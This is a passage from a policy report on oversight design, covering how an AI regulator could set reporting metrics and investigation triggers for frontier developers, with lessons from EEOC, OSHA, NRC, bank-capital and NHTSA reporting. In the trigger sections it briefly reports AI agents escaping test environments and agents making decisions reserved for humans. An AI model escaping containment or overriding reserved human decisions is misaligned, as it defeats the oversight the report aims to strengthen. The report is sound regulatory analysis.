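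Even a very surprising gap does not show what caused it. The EEOC once sued the retailer Sears because women held relatively few of its sales jobs paid by commission. The agency relied on statistics and called no women to testify that Sears had rejected them. In 1988 an appeals court upheld a ruling for the company, which had argued successfully that fewer women wanted those jobs. More recent rulings cited in the EEOC's proposal hold that statistics must compare employees in similar positions and usually prove little on their own.

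An agency that screens thousands of companies will also find some large gaps by chance. If none of the 110,000 employers discriminated, about 2,500 would fall at least two standard deviations below the expected number on a single comparison, such as women in sales. The test is a reasonable way to choose which companies to look at first, as long as officials keep in mind how many they tested.

### The attempt to add pay

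In 2016 the EEOC tried to make the form more revealing by adding pay. For each job category, employers would report how many staff of each race and sex fell into each of 12 pay bands, and how many hours they worked. With ten job categories and 14 combinations of race and sex, a site's form would grow from 140 boxes to 1,680 for headcounts and another 1,680 for hours.

The White House budget office suspended the requirement in 2017 before anyone had filed. In 2019 a federal court ordered the EEOC to reinstate it, and employers filed figures for 2017 and 2018. By then, the agency had raised its estimate of the yearly cost to employers from about $54 million to more than $600 million. In 2020 it dropped the pay section because it had decided the data weren't useful enough to justify the burden.

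A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the data in 2022. It thought pay data could help the EEOC decide which employers to examine, but found serious weaknesses in this collection. The pay bands were wide, and the job categories combined very different work. A hospital's surgeons and nurses all count as professionals, for example, so a pay gap between men and women in that category might only reflect which jobs they held. The form also left out experience and qualifications. The panel recommended collecting pay for individual workers instead.

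The EEOC greatly increased the number of boxes on its form without adding the facts that would explain a gap. A trial with a few employers could have revealed this problem before the agency required tens of thousands of them to complete the form.

### The 2026 proposal to end the form

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 and the related forms for unions, schools and local governments. Chair Andrea Lucas and Brittany Panuccio voted in favour, and Kalpana Kotagal voted against.

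Lucas argued that the reports might encourage employers to discriminate, because an employer that expects trouble over an imbalance could illegally hire or promote people by race or sex to correct it. The EEOC adds that a company with balanced figures could wrongly conclude that it had complied with the law. It also says the forms may be unconstitutional, because they make employers classify people by race even when no one has accused those employers of wrongdoing. It considers the burden excessive because investigators can ask a particular company for the records they need.

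Kotagal replied that the change would damage the agency's ability to investigate when it already lacked staff and money. She also warned employers that future commissioners could bring the form back. Yang fears that companies will stop collecting the data and have nothing to give investigators who ask for it. Annette Tyman, a lawyer at the firm Seyfarth Shaw, doubts that enforcement would suffer directly, because the figures are so general. She thinks the larger loss would be a benchmark that some employers use to compare themselves with their industry.

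The rule was not final on 4 December 2026, so the duty to file remained in the regulations. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that the EEOC received more than 2,800 comments and sent a final version to the White House for review on 9 November. In practice the collection had already stopped, because the agency never opened its filing system for the 2025 data and let the form's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act expire on 30 November. An employer that filed nothing could probably rely on that lapse as a defence.

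The constitutional objection depends on racial classification, so it doesn't apply to a count of chip-hours. The argument about incentives does apply to AI. A developer that expects questions about a low share of reviewed changes could tell its staff to approve thousands of changes they haven't read. The reported share would then rise while oversight got worse. A developer whose figures looked normal might also stop looking for problems.

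The argument for targeted requests, which depend on some earlier sign of a problem, is weaker for AI than for employment. Rejected applicants know they were rejected, and tens of thousands of people a year tell the EEOC what they suspect. People outside an AI company can't see whether anyone reviews its agents' work, and only a few employees can.

Like the Commerce Department's abandoned quarterly filing, the episode shows how easily a reporting scheme can end. Congress allowed the EEO-1 but did not require it, so two commissioners could start to abolish a form that had been in use for 60 years. The EEOC stopped collecting a related form in 1981 after the White House budget office rejected a revision, and skipped two others in 2024 to save money. An AI statute should require the reports, set aside money to collect them, and make the regulator explain any missed quarter to Congress.

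State law can preserve part of a data series when a federal agency stops collecting it. California, Illinois and Massachusetts require their own workforce or pay reports, and Colorado's requirement begins in July 2027. A federal AI law that stopped states from requiring reports would prevent them from providing the same backup for AI data.

### Injury rates and workplace inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses employers' figures more directly. Many workplaces must send it a yearly summary of the injuries and illnesses they have recorded. From this OSHA calculates how many cases were serious enough to keep someone off work, restrict their duties or move them to another job:

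rate = serious cases × 200,000 ÷ total hours worked.

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working full-time for a year. A warehouse with 20 serious cases in 500,000 hours would have a rate of 20 × 200,000 ÷ 500,000 = 8 cases per 100 full-time workers.

In the 2023 version of its targeting programme, OSHA drew up inspection lists from four groups of workplaces. Two were workplaces with high injury and illness rates in 2021 and those whose rates had been rising since 2019. The other two were random samples, one of workplaces with low rates, to check whether their records were accurate, and one of workplaces that had failed to report. A high rate could put a workplace on the list, but OSHA could impose a penalty only if inspectors found a breach.

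This kind of targeting can prevent injuries. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied an earlier version of the programme, in which OSHA chose some workplaces at random from its list. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many with a better rule for choosing workplaces.

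However, employers record far fewer injuries than occur. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared several sources of injury records in Michigan in 2006 and estimated that the national survey, which depends on employers' logs, missed more than 60% of work-related injuries and illnesses. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them to give less treatment than an injury needed, so that the injury would not have to go on record or would look less serious. In 2021 the GAO found that employers had filed no summary for more than half of the workplaces that appeared to need one.

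Under-reporting also distorts the choice of whom to inspect. An employer that records every injury looks more dangerous than a similar employer that hides half of its injuries, so inspectors may visit the more honest one. OSHA's random checks on low-rate workplaces reduce this problem, and an AI regulator should copy them more closely than any other part of OSHA's programme. If Northmoor reported an excellent review time every quarter, examiners should occasionally check the records behind that figure.

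### With only a handful of developers

The EEOC can tell what is normal for a car dealer because thousands of car dealers file reports. An AI regulator would have reports from perhaps five developers, and the standard deviation test gives absurd results with so few.

Suppose Northmoor reports that people reviewed 4% of its 250,000 AI-written changes, and the other four developers report 12%, 15%, 30% and 45%. Their average is 25.5%, so by the EEOC's method we would expect 63,750 reviewed changes at Northmoor. It has 10,000, a shortfall of about 247 standard deviations. This result only rules out chance in which changes people reviewed, an explanation nobody had proposed. The formula also assumes that each review is a separate decision, but one policy can determine whether thousands of changes are reviewed.

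The regulator wants to know whether Northmoor's share is unusual for a developer. The other four companies' shares have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so Northmoor's is only 1.4 standard deviations below their average. Four companies are too few to establish what is normal, and one of the five will always be lowest. The differences may also come from how each company defines review.

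Bass Pro wanted to know which competitors the EEOC had compared it with, and a developer facing an investigation would want to know the same. With only four possible peers, an honest answer could also reveal a rival's confidential figure.

Comparing teams inside one company avoids much of the difficulty of comparing companies. The EEOC had figures for individual Bass Pro stores, and an AI regulator could ask what share of changes people review in each research team. Teams at one developer are more likely to use the same definitions and logs, and the regulator can discuss their figures with the company without revealing another company's. If people review 30% of the changes in most teams but 2% in the team that trains models, examiners can start with that team. Comparing teams wouldn't reveal a weakness they all share, so the regulator also needs to compare the company with its own past and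 with fixed limits, as regulators do in other sectors where few companies file reports.

The EEOC needs its forms partly because it can't investigate 110,000 employers, but an AI regulator with enough staff could examine all five developers every year. It would then use the figures mainly to decide when to visit a developer early and which teams to look at first. Speed matters more here than in employment. The Bass Pro case took four and a half years to go from charge to lawsuit, while the steep rise in Anthropic's automation figure took only six months.

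## Sectors where reported figures set off regulatory action

Employment regulators use companies' figures mainly to choose whom to examine. In some other sectors, the law or the agency's rules set in advance what officials do when a figure crosses a threshold. US nuclear inspectors look more closely at a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly too often, and bank regulators must restrict, and eventually close, a bank that runs short of capital. Car safety regulators also receive detailed figures but can decide whether to act.

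### Nuclear power: scrams, colours and columns

The operators of America's 95 nuclear reactors report 17 performance indicators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every quarter, including cooling-water leaks, the readiness of emergency power supplies and staff performance in drills. The NRC gives each indicator a colour and combines the results with its own inspections. It has used this system, called the Reactor Oversight Process, since April 2000.

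One indicator measures how often a reactor has an unplanned scram, or rapid shutdown:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours of critical operation in those quarters.

A reactor is critical while it sustains a nuclear chain reaction. One that runs 80% of the time is critical for about 7,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly a yearly count. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency chose the limits.

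| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Basis for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | None |
| White | Above 3.0 | About 95% of plants had stayed within this limit in past data |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | The estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core rises by 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | Above 25.0 | The estimated yearly chance rises by 1 in 10,000 |

Only the limit between Green and White comes from comparing plants. The NRC decided against setting it at the average plus two standard deviations, because a few very poor performers would have raised the limit for everyone. For the higher limits, it used computer models of a sample of plants to estimate how much the risk of an accident would rise with more scrams.

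The rate depends on operating hours as well as the number of scrams. Three scrams in 8,000 hours give a rate of 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 2.6, which is Green, but three scrams in 5,000 hours give 4.2, which is White. GlobalSpec reported that Callaway, a reactor in Missouri, came under closer oversight after three scrams in 2020 and unusually few operating hours.

The indicator includes scrams that operators start by hand because something looks wrong. Industry representatives warned that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor if doing so would worsen its figures. The NRC tested an alternative for six months but kept the original measure because the alternative would probably have missed some scrams. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty. If it counted every halted agent run against a developer, the developer could improve its figures by letting faulty agents continue.

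The NRC uses the colours to decide how closely to supervise a reactor, following a five-column table called the action matrix. A reactor with only Green results stays in column 1 and gets routine inspections. A White result moves it to column 2, where inspectors check that the operator has found the cause and prevented a repeat. A Yellow result moves it to column 3, where the inspection is broader. In column 4 the NRC examines the plant's whole safety management and considers issuing an order, and a reactor in column 5 is not allowed to operate.

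The process worked as intended at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee. Its operator reported a White scram rate on 22 April 2024. The rate returned to Green in the second quarter, but the NRC still inspected the operator's response, finishing on 12 December, according to its letter *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant*. An operator therefore can't end an inquiry by waiting for old scrams to drop out of the four-quarter window. However, the inspection finished almost eight months after the report, which would be slow for an inquiry into an AI developer. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) lists both Watts Bar reactors among the five that needed extra inspection for 2025, though possibly for a different reason.

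### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had received only Green ratings under the new process when its owner discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel in March 2002. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded about six inches of steel. Only a thin lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

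One of the performance indicators measured leaks, but only from known sources, and nobody had identified the source of this one. It also compared leakage with a fixed limit, when a comparison with the plant's own past would have revealed a rise. Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998. After the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, leakage stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, roughly two and a half to four times the old level. The NRC's limit for such leaks was 1 gallon a minute, so even if the indicator had covered them, it would have shown at most 25% of the limit, and it turns White only above 50%.

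Inspectors had other clues. FirstEnergy cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before, 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The NRC inspectors based at the plant didn't understand what the deposits meant. From 2000 the agency also limited its inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the reports stopped mentioning the clues. And because the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, it gave the plant less attention.

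The NRC already had evidence that its indicators might work less well for a plant like Davis-Besse. Before introducing them, it tested them on 17 reactors whose performance it had previously rated. The indicators generally separated the best performers from the worst but were less effective for those rated average, which included Davis-Besse.

GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect early signs that a company's approach to safety is declining. The NRC disagreed, arguing that this would involve it in managing the plants. It also complained that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the NRC must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. The NRC was right about this reliance. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the agency about Davis-Besse. But the reliance is also a reason to look for evidence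 that doesn't come from the company's own account.

### The NRC's changes in 2026

The NRC relaxed the process in January 2026. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners decided that several White results would no longer move a plant from column 2 to column 3. They also decided not to count a White inspection finding in the action matrix if the operator had identified the problem itself, though inspectors will still follow it up.

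An AI regulator could sensibly copy the rule on self-identified problems, because it gives companies a reason to look for them. Ignoring an accumulation of White results is harder to defend, because several modest weaknesses at one plant may share a cause, such as poor management, that deserves a broader inspection.

On 25 March the NRC's commissioners voted to cut back the inspection programme. Together with earlier changes, this reduces routine safety inspection hours by 38%. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) described the revisions as the most substantial since 2000. The staff paper for the vote, NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), justified the cuts by citing improved performance. Scrams have roughly halved since the early 2000s. The average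 yearly number of indicators outside Green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

Those improvements are real, but inspectors learn less from an indicator that is nearly always Green. The NRC has not lowered its scram limit as plants have improved.

The staff also proposed ending the procedure for verifying indicators and moving its important parts into other inspections. Under that procedure (NRC, 2024), inspectors compared the number of scrams in an operator's quarterly figures with the number in its separate event reports, and checked its operating hours. The staff argued that these checks had uncovered very few violations, but operators may have reported accurately because they expected someone to check. The staff also recommended spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion, the process that damaged Davis-Besse.

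The industry also wants to drop the indicator that counts scrams with complications, such as a loss of the normal water supply. Riti (2026) argues for this in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Another indicator already includes those scrams, and four of the eight questions that companies have submitted about reporting since 2022 concerned the indicator the industry wants to drop. In the NRC's own tests, though, that indicator identified every significant scram event for which there was enough information.

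### Banking: capital ratios with mandatory consequences

In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take certain steps when a bank's capital falls too low. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund have to pay.

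Banks file detailed accounts within about 30 days of the end of each quarter. Regulators calculate most capital ratios by dividing capital by assets weighted for risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio uses unweighted total assets. Tier 1 and common equity tier 1 are narrower definitions of capital.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage | Main consequence |
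|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | It must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and file a recovery plan, generally within 45 days |
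| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must also take a stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | | The regulator must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it and the deposit insurer agree that another course is better |

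A bank must meet all four minimums to be well or adequately capitalized, and missing one moves it to a lower category. Regulators can also treat a bank as one category lower because of unsafe practices, so they have some discretion to act before its ratios fall.

There is good evidence that banks responded to the law. *The impact of FDICIA and prompt corrective action on bank capital and risk* (Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after FDICIA passed, without taking more credit risk to compensate. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reported that prompt corrective action had encouraged banks to add capital and helped regulators close failing ones in an orderly way.

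Between 2008 and 2011, 414 insured banks failed, and by the end of 2009 the deposit insurance fund had a deficit of $20.9 billion. GAO found that every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for low capital had cost the fund money. The losses were similar, as a share of assets, to those at failed banks that had not gone through it.

The main problem was that capital falls only when a bank records a loss. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital, a leverage ratio of 6%. Its assets include $200 million in loans to property developers, who will fail to repay $50 million. Until the bank records that loss, it still reports 6% and looks well capitalized. Once it does, it has $10 million in capital and $950 million in assets, a ratio of about 1%. It drops from the top category to the bottom in a single quarter, and the regulator has no chance to take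 the steps meant for the categories in between.

Examiners often noticed trouble earlier, in banks' bad loans, weak earnings or heavy lending to one kind of borrower. GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider triggers based on these signs as well as on capital. Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, was well capitalized when regulators closed it in September 2008 after customers withdrew billions of dollars. Silicon Valley Bank was also well capitalized in its last quarterly report before it failed in a run in March 2023.

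A mandatory consequence also gives people a reason to alter the figure that triggers it. In May 2008, IndyMac, a California savings bank, received $18 million from its parent company. The Treasury Department's inspector general found that a senior official at the bank's regulator had let IndyMac count the money in its accounts for March, which kept its reported capital at the "well capitalized" level. IndyMac failed that July, and its failure cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

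### Cars: early warning reports

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after more than 270 people died in crashes involving faulty Firestone tyres, mostly on Ford vehicles. Rules made by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require larger vehicle makers to report every quarter on claims of deaths and injuries, property damage, consumer complaints, warranty repairs and field reports. They sort most of these by vehicle part and have 60 days after the quarter ends to file.

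NHTSA staff look for unusual patterns in complaints and claims. They can then question the manufacturer or open a formal investigation, which may lead to a recall. The agency is not required to act at any fixed number of complaints or claims.

The system failed to reveal a deadly fault in General Motors' small cars. The ignition switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007, an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbag failures, but a panel decided the data did not justify it. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

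The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised both GM and NHTSA in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). Manufacturers could categorise faults largely as they chose, so complaints about one defect could be split across several categories. NHTSA didn't check whether the reports were complete or analyse them with sound statistical methods. It also had a 2007 report by a Wisconsin state trooper that linked the ignition switch to an airbag failure in a fatal crash, but its staff didn't pursue it.

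An agency that only looks for patterns in the reports companies file won't find claims the companies left out. Honda admitted leaving 1,729 death and injury claims out of its reports over 11 years, and in January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million for that and other reporting failures.

### The crash order for automated vehicles

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars whose software steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. Companies may have to report a crash if the software was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

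The agency issued the order under its existing power to demand information, so it didn't need a new law. It has since amended the order several times. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes, and the April 2025 amendment gave them five. The amendment also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was a towed car. That change reduced paperwork, but it also means that crash totals from before and after June 2025, when it took effect, are not directly comparable.

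In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after receiving reports of four crashes under the order. In each crash, the driver-assistance software was running in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or dust, and one crash killed a pedestrian. NHTSA could act on so few crashes because each report described the circumstances, which were similar. The number of crashes alone would not have stood out in a statistical test.

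The order has also contributed to a recall. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo's robotaxis over 22 incidents, including crashes that the company had reported. Some of the cars had hit gates and chains. Waymo fixed its software by the end of the year and formally recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, and NHTSA closed the case that July.

A remaining weakness is that companies may report incompletely or late. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company left the dragging out of its first reports. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late.

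NHTSA also warns against ranking companies by their crash totals. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so the totals have the same bias as workplace injury records. The totals don't account for distance driven either.

### What fits an industry with five developers

| | Reactor indicators | Bank capital | Car early warning reports | Automated-vehicle crash order |
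|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of filers | 95 reactors | More than 4,000 banks | Many makers of vehicles, tyres and child seats | 108 companies at the start |
| Maturity of the measure | High for scrams, lower for management quality | High, but losses appear late | Moderate, with inconsistent fault categories | Low, with changing rules and no adjustment for distance |
| Discretion or obligation to act | NRC rules call for an inspection after a White result | The law requires restrictions and eventually closure, with exceptions | Discretion | Discretion |
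| Delay | Weeks to report; almost eight months to finish inspecting Watts Bar 2 | About 30 days to report; losses can take much longer to appear | 60 days to report; more than six years from the rejected GM proposal to the recall | Five days for serious crashes; 14 months to close the Waymo case |

Frontier AI has fewer reporting companies than any of these sectors, and its metrics are at least as unsettled as those for automated vehicles. Five companies are too few for a regulator to set a limit that 95% of them meet. The regulator also has no equivalent of the NRC's accident models to estimate how much a fall in human review raises the risk of a disaster.

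The banking law's mandatory restrictions would be hard to justify for most AI metrics. Northmoor spends $1.5 billion a quarter on computing power, so an order that wrongly stopped all its computing for ten days would waste more than $160 million. An unnecessary inspection would cost far less. The NRC's response to a White result is a better model, because the agency must find out what happened but doesn't assume that the company did anything wrong. If officials could choose whether to inspect, they might decline when an investigation was needed, as NHTSA did with GM.

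Davis-Besse is a strong argument for comparing each developer's figures with its own past figures. The automated-vehicle order is useful for rare events, because a handful of detailed reports can reveal a shared cause that no percentage would. NHTSA can also amend the order quickly, which suits measures that are still changing, although an agency can weaken a requirement just as quickly.

The NRC's old check on scrams would be easy to apply to AI developers. A developer might report that its agents made none of the decisions reserved for people, then file an incident report describing an agent that made one. An examiner could find the contradiction by comparing the two filings, without seeing any of the company's logs.

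When a bank failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, the banking law also requires an inspector general to investigate why the bank failed and recommend how to prevent another such loss. An AI law could require a similar review after any serious incident at a developer whose reported figures had looked normal. With only five companies, such incidents may be the best evidence of which metrics need replacing.

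## Setting triggers and opening an investigation

A trigger connects a figure in a report to a step that officials take. Without one, an agency could see the review share at Northmoor, the hypothetical developer, fall from 20% to 4% and do nothing for a year. But if the agency set too many triggers, its staff would spend the year looking into harmless changes.

### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | AI example | Harmless explanation to rule out | Whom to examine |
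|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | AI agents made at least one decision that the company reserves for people | Someone recorded the wrong approver | That developer |
| Rate of change | The compute that agents use without approval doubles in a quarter | One large project that managers had planned | That developer |
| Departure from a commitment | The company promised human approval of every change to its monitoring software, and 60 changes have none | The approvals are in a different system | That developer |
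| Discrepancy between sources | A filing lists no serious incidents, but a newspaper describes one | The company had not yet discovered it | That developer |
| Missing or late filing | The line for time to review is blank | A software change broke the log | That developer |
| Pattern across developers | The review share halves at four developers in the same quarter | The regulator changed its definition | The industry |

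Fixed thresholds work best for counts that should be zero, such as the number of decisions reserved for humans that AI agents made anyway. For most other metrics, a regulator would have little basis for choosing a threshold.

A rate-of-change trigger needs only the developer's own past figures. If Anthropic had filed reports in February, May and August 2026, a trigger set at 10 percentage points a quarter would have fired at least once, because the share of its AI R&D that Claude leads rose by about 25 points over those two quarters. The rule also needs a minimum size, so that a rise from one unapproved experiment to two, which is a 100% increase, doesn't set off the trigger.

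A broken commitment is the best reason to examine a developer. The developer chose the standard itself, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the standard was right, and breaking it already violates California law. But developers may respond by promising less, unless the law sets a minimum for what they must promise.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about their agents' escapes from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but these gave no overall picture, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The office therefore asked how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know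 what their own agents are doing. A discrepancy like this may therefore reveal poor detection rather than concealment, and the regulator should want to know about either.

A missing filing is the easiest trigger to prove, and the regulator should treat it as more serious if the missing figure had been getting worse in earlier filings.

### One developer or a wider pattern

Most triggers concern one developer and justify examining only that developer. A systemic investigation needs evidence of a pattern, which can be within a single company. If Northmoor filed late in spring, exceeded its agents' spending limit in summer and broke a review commitment in autumn, the regulator could miss weak management as the common cause by opening three narrow inquiries. It should instead investigate how the company oversees its research as a whole.

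A pattern across developers justifies an industry-wide inquiry even if nobody has broken a rule. In 2026, for example, agents from several companies escaped from test environments within a few months. Investigating OpenAI alone would not have shown whether developers were all relying on the same weak method of isolating their tests.

One developer's trigger can also lead to a wider inquiry. If Northmoor's monitor failed because of a fault in rented software, the regulator should ask every other developer whether they rent the same software.

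### How many alarms would be false

Suppose the industry has grown to eight developers, each reporting 12 metrics every quarter. The regulator receives 8 × 4 × 12 = 384 readings a year. It has set its triggers so that 2% of readings with no problem behind them set off an alarm. Two developers have a real problem, and the triggers have a 70% chance of catching each one.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Real problems caught | Share of alarms that are real |
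|---|---|---|---|
| One breach is enough | 384 × 0.02 = 7.7 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | 15% |
| Two breaches in successive quarters | 384 × 0.02² = 0.15 | 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 | 86% |

Under the one-breach rule, more than five out of six alarms are false. Waiting for a second breach removes nearly all the false alarms, but the regulator then misses about half of the real problems, up from 30%, and detects the rest three months later. Three months is a long delay for a metric that changes as fast as Anthropic's automation figure did.

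The second row also assumes that one quarter's result is unrelated to the next, which is often untrue. If Northmoor changes what it counts as a review, its figure will look odd in both quarters. If half of all false alarms recurred this way, the two-quarter rule would produce 384 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 3.8 false alarms a year rather than 0.15. Real problems tend to persist too, so the rule might catch as many as 1.4 of them. The two-quarter rule would still be more selective, but by much less than the table shows.

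The regulator can use both rules if each triggers a different response. A first breach should lead to a letter with a few questions. With about nine alarms a year, each developer would receive roughly one letter a year, which is a small burden. A second breach in a row could justify a more demanding response.

The same arithmetic helps define an industry-wide pattern. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three or more developers setting off the same trigger in the same quarter would be about 1 in 2,400. With 12 metrics reported quarterly, that would happen about once in 50 years. When three developers set off the same trigger in one quarter, something has almost certainly affected all of them, although it may only be a new instruction on the reporting form.

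### Nobody knows what value is dangerous

The hardest objection to any trigger is that nobody can say how low a review share must fall, or how much research AI must lead, before the danger becomes unacceptable. Bodkin and colleagues raise this problem about the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published metrics would lead to limits on its work. In a survey they cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One warned, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

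The objection is decisive against rules that would automatically stop a company's research when a metric reaches a set value. It is much weaker against rules that prompt a regulator to ask questions, because a regulator can ask about a figure that is merely surprising, and answering an unnecessary letter takes a developer only a few days of staff time.

Some limits also follow from staff capacity. Suppose Northmoor has 20 reviewers who can each properly read 30 flagged transcripts a week, or 600 in total. If the monitors send them 900, either the backlog grows by 300 a week or reviewers read less carefully. The regulator can set a trigger at 600 flagged transcripts a week without a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

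Another approach is to make each developer state in advance the value at which it would slow down or add safeguards. A developer that crossed that value without acting would have broken its commitment. Developers would be tempted to choose values they never expected to reach, so the regulator would need the power to reject a proposed value and explain why.

### Comprehension audits as an alternative

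Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people still understand the research. An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and studies its code, design and results. The auditor then meets with the people responsible for perhaps 90 minutes, giving them too little notice to learn the work beforehand. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions.

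At least one person must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, code and process. Good familiarity is enough for the findings, and nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.

The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release systems, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause normally stays in place during the appeal.

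If staff don't understand 25% of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Even at 5%, though, 17 audits would find at least one failure about 58% of the time (1 − 0.95^17). A single failure therefore justifies more audits, but it is weak evidence that the company has lost control of its research.

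The proposal replaces an arbitrary number with an expert's judgement of whether an answer was good enough. As in a thesis examination, that judgement can be fair without being precise, but two auditors might grade the same team differently. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the audits, that the grading standards are immature and that few outside organisations have the expertise to run them. A team could also give excellent answers about an experiment that it should never have run, so showing that a team understands its work doesn't establish that the work is safe.

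The audits would work better alongside metric reports than as a replacement for them. If the reports showed that human review had collapsed in Northmoor's training team but not elsewhere, auditors would know where to begin. They should still choose some work at random, in case a team with normal figures has stopped paying attention. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which failures would not restrict the developer's work. A regulator should see the results before giving auditors the power to stop releases.

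### A graded response

| Step | When to take it | Evidence needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | After any trigger | The reading itself, once staff have ruled out a clerical error | A few questions, with ten working days to answer |
| Enlarged reporting | The answer leaves a doubt, or the breach recurs | A second reading, or an answer that the other figures do not support | Monthly figures for each team, for up to a year |
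| For-cause examination | The regulator suspects a false figure, a broken commitment or a failing safeguard | A specific reason, in writing, with the records or testimony behind it | One developer and the subjects named |
| Industry-wide inquiry | Three or more developers show the same change, or share a likely cause | The pattern, without suspicion of any one company | The same questions to every developer |
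| Penalty | An investigation finds a breach | Records and testimony that prove a breach of a specific duty, after the developer has replied | The maximum in the statute |
| Emergency order | Severe harm is happening or imminent | Technical evidence of what the model can do and which safeguards have failed | A short period, unless a court extends it |

The deadlines are suggestions, but regulators should require stronger evidence for more burdensome responses. A metric alone is enough for a query, but it is enough for a penalty only if the law sets a minimum value and the developer misses it.

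Officials shouldn't have to take every step in order. If an employee provides an email telling staff to approve changes without reading them, the regulator should go straight to an examination, because a query would give managers time to delete the evidence. The regulator should also be able to scale back its scrutiny. If Northmoor's monthly figures look normal for two quarters, the extra reporting should end, so that the company has a reason to improve.

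A regulator that examines a single developer should usually run an industry-wide inquiry at the same time. After the Hugging Face breach, for instance, a regulator could have examined OpenAI's logs while asking every other developer how it isolated its tests.

### Demanding answers in the United States

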